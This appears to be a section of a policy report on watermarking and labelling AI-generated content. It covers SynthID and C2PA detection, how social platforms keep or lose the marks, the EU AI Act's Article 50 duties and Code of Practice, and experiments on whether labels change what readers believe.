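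Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google had opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October. The detector covers images, video and audio marked by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google also sets daily limits and bans bulk checks by software. These limits hinder attackers but also stop researchers from checking thousands of suspicious images.

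"Watermark detected", one of the two answers Google's SynthID Detector can give, means that AI from a participating company probably generated or edited the file. The detector points to the marked segments in video and audio, but for an image it reports only whether a mark exists (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A real photo with an AI-retouched sky may therefore get the same answer as an image generated entirely by AI.

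A user can conclude very little from a "Watermark not detected" result. The file may be genuine, but it may also come from a model that adds no SynthID mark, such as Grok or Meta AI, or have been made before the model's developer adopted SynthID. Editing may also have destroyed the mark. OpenAI's tool likewise gives no verdict when it finds nothing. A propagandist could still present a negative result as proof that a fake is real.

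Many other AI companies offer no usable check. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Do social networks keep and show the marks?

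Few people will upload a picture to a detector before they believe it, so the marks depend heavily on social networks to read and display them. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a valid C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to see.

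Indicator ran a much larger test in the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a platform labelled a file depended on which tool had made it, which device uploaded it and where it was uploaded.

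Part of the trouble is that platforms look for different kinds of information. Meta AI stored its notice in an older, unsigned type of metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not pick up, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Pinterest recognised the C2PA records on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's. Companies could fix such mismatches fairly easily. Both Indicator tests came before new legal duties took effect in August 2026, so current rates may be higher. But Indicator tested AI content from tools whose makers had promised to mark it. Propagandists can choose other tools or strip the marks first, so platforms would probably catch a smaller share of their posts.

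### Use against propagandists

Like text watermarks, signed records and SynthID do not cover models that propagandists run themselves. Some commercial services have had gaps too. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a C2PA record nor a visible watermark. Certified camera footage remains useful whichever model the propagandist uses.

Anyone can delete a signed record, but forging one is hard without a trusted key. A SynthID watermark is harder to remove, and is probably strong enough to catch people who repost an image without much thought, but a government could probably defeat it. Young and colleagues expect that state attackers could defeat even the best current signed records, watermarks and fingerprints.

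A platform that reads the marks during upload can label a post as soon as it appears. If the platform misses them, the correction comes late. Snopes fact-checkers identified the watermark in the McConnell picture only after the picture had spread widely, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

Signatures and labels can harm lawful users. A signature can reveal who made a recording, which is dangerous for someone filming police abuse. Microsoft is working on ways to verify footage without exposing the signer. Honest disclosure can also lead to unwanted labels. In 2024 Meta began to label pictures on Facebook and Instagram as made with AI. The Verge reports that photographers complained when the label appeared on real photos they had edited in Photoshop, which had automatically added Content Credentials to their files. Meta changed the wording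 to "AI Info".

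## The EU's marking and labelling duties, and how readers respond to labels

AI companies in Europe marked their output largely by choice until August 2026, when the EU's AI Act made marking compulsory. Article 50 of the Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use those systems professionally. When a newspaper illustrates a story with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

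### What providers and deployers must do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as AI-made. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The feasibility condition protects providers considerably, so a provider probably doesn't break the law merely because heavy editing destroys its text watermark.

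The marking duty doesn't apply when a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the substance of the user's material unchanged. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidance also exempts source code and AI translations. Claude's translations may still carry a mark, because Anthropic watermarks everything its supported models write.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, public health and the economy. Deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count, so an AI-generated "whistleblower" needs a label, but footage of an actor hired to play one does not, because no AI made it. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure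 without any special tool, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The main exception is for text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer can leave out the label if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing the text and either a knowledgeable person has examined its substance or an editor has had real power to change or reject it. A spell-check isn't enough. Deepfakes have no such exception, although evidently satirical or artistic works may carry a less obtrusive notice.

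Private individuals have no labelling duty, even if they make deepfakes and post them on social media. This exemption does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity or does it for an organisation.

Article 50(1) separately requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the examples.

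Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that grace period ended on schedule. Deployers had no extra time, but they need not label pictures, audio or video generated before 2 August. For text, the publication date counts, so articles generated earlier still need labels if they are published now.

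The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky notes. Such a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique, so six independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although authorities may still investigate them. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

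The legal researcher Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. The Code therefore generally requires at least two layers of marking. In practice, this means a signed, time-stamped provenance record and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry such a record, so a watermark is enough.

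Even the watermark is compulsory only for text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

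The 150-word threshold makes sense for quality but leaves a large gap for propaganda, since most social media posts and replies are shorter. If providers use the exemption, pooling an account's short posts won't help investigators, because none of them will carry a mark.

Under the Code, providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge, and must always give free and unlimited access to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups. Social networks are not on that list. OpenAI admits researchers to its text detector case by case, which looks narrower than the access the Code requires. By 2 February 2027 providers must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. Investigators would then no longer have to try each company's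 tool in turn.

These rules largely do not cover open-weight models, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and the European Commission treats a model as only a component of a system. Someone who releases a complete image generator under an open-source licence must make sure that it marks its pictures, but this duty does not apply to someone who releases only the model. The Commission still encourages developers to build marking into models as well.

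By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The 103 that signed the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI, ByteDance and DeepSeek are not among them, but the Act still applies to any of these companies that offer generative AI in the EU. The 219 that signed the section for deployers include news sites, advertising agencies and public bodies, but covert propagandists have no reason to sign it.

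### Marking worldwide or only in Europe

United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* treats Anthropic's worldwide marking as a choice that goes beyond what the law requires, probably made because one system is cheaper to run than two. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU.

The difference matters for influence operations because people who write propaganda for Europeans often work outside Europe. An operator who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN server in the United States would probably get unmarked text, even if the intended readers are French.

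It is unclear whether OpenAI's approach satisfies the Act. United Nations University reads Article 50(2) as covering only systems used within the EU. The Commission's Guidelines interpret the Act as also covering providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. They exempt incidental or unforeseeable use, but only for systems that are not on the EU market, so the exemption does not apply to ChatGPT, which is on that market. Under the Guidelines, an article that ChatGPT writes in New York for readers in Paris might need a mark. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

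### A campaign group and a covert network

Suppose a Spanish tenants' group uses ChatGPT to campaign for rent controls, while a foreign network like CopyCop runs an open-weight model on its own servers and publishes fake local news for French readers. Article 50 applies to them as follows:

| | Tenants' group | Covert network |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark the output? | OpenAI | The network itself |
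| Who must label deepfakes and public-interest text? | The group | The network |
| Who can enforce the duties? | The EU's AI Office against OpenAI; a national authority against the group | A national authority, in principle |
| What is the main obstacle? | Proving that nobody reviewed the text | Finding the operators and collecting a fine |

The tenants' group can publish an AI-written article on rents without a label if someone qualified has reviewed it and the group takes responsibility for it. Under the Code, a signatory must name the responsible person and document how it organises reviews, but need not record each one. If the group makes a realistic clip of the housing minister evicting a family, it must label the clip even if someone has carefully checked it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can act against OpenAI because OpenAI supplies both the model and the chatbot. In most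 other cases, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules.

The covert network is probably both a provider and a deployer, because it puts its own system into service and directs the output at the EU. If an intelligence service runs the network, it might argue that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A court is unlikely to hear that argument, because an authority would first have to identify the operators and get hold of their money. The developer that released the open-weight model has no duty under Article 50 for what the network publishes.

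Social media platforms are easier to reach, but they are not deployers when they just carry other people's posts. The Guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks and labels. Garina notes that the largest platforms have separate duties concerning deepfakes under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law may be more useful than Article 50 against a foreign propaganda network.

### Do labels change what people believe?

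Labelling a text as AI-written can be accurate without making the text less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

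The description "expert AI model" may have made the source seem more credible, so an ordinary label might have a larger effect. But the result is plausible, because an argument can persuade people no matter who wrote it.

Labels had more effect on headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, though the effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". The AI label lowered trust whether a headline was true or false, and even when a person had written it. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

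The two results may differ because readers of a headline have little to judge except its source, while readers of a longer message can also judge its arguments. If so, labels will be least effective against well-argued propaganda.

A deepfake may influence viewers even after an explicit warning that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

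Labels might still limit how far propaganda spreads. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. Labels would therefore help most on platforms that promote posts according to engagement.

### False confidence in everything else

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that watermarks and detectors may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. People who get used to AI labels may also take a missing label as a sign that something is real.

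The best-known evidence on how labels affect unlabelled content comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left other headlines unmarked. Among 5,271 participants, those who saw the warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. In a further experiment with 1,568 people, the effect disappeared, and reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Readers may interpret AI labels differently from fact-checkers' warnings, so the effect may differ in size.

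A simple calculation shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts are AI-generated, and a covert network wrote two of them. Without labels, a reader who assumes a post is human-made will be right 80% of the time. If lawful users label all 18 of their AI posts, 80 of the 82 unlabelled posts, or 98%, are human-made. Readers would then have good reason to trust the origin of unlabelled posts more than before, and they would extend that trust to the network's two posts. If lawful users label only a third of their AI posts, 85% of unlabelled posts are human-made, and readers who treat a missing label as proof of human origin will often be wrong.

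Marking genuine material, as in Pennycook's further experiment, might reduce this problem. Signing camera footage works similarly, but it invites the misplaced confidence Ziv describes.

Altay and Gilardi found distrust towards true headlines with an AI label, which propagandists could exploit by forging watermarks. United Nations University cites researchers at ETH Zurich who forged watermarks with a success rate above 80% for under $50.

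### How far the duties reach propagandists

Article 50 applies to people and organisations as well as to the companies that sell AI, so it legally covers propagandists who run their own models. But European authorities can enforce it only against those they can identify and fine.

This makes the Act more useful against commercial firms inside the EU than against foreign intelligence services. For example, if the French advertising agency that used Claude to fill its fake news sites published such articles today without review, it would have to label those on matters of public interest. If it didn't, a French authority could fine it without proving any of them false. The authority would need evidence that AI wrote the articles, which Claude's watermark or Anthropic's records might supply. The agency could reply that an editor had checked them, but that would be hard to believe for so many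 articles.

People who intend to deceive can leave off the label, claim that a human reviewed the content, or pose as private individuals. Employees of a troll farm don't qualify for the exemption for private individuals, but investigators must first discover that they work for one.

The law requires deployers to inform readers by the time they first see the content. If a deployer doesn't, any fine comes after publication, and possibly after the election the content was meant to influence.

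Honest publishers bear most of the burden of labelling. They must set up procedures for it, and the headline experiments suggest that readers will trust their accurate AI-assisted work less once it carries a label. They can avoid labelling text if someone competent reviews each piece before publication. This exception gives publishers a reason to check AI-written text, which may help readers more than a label would.
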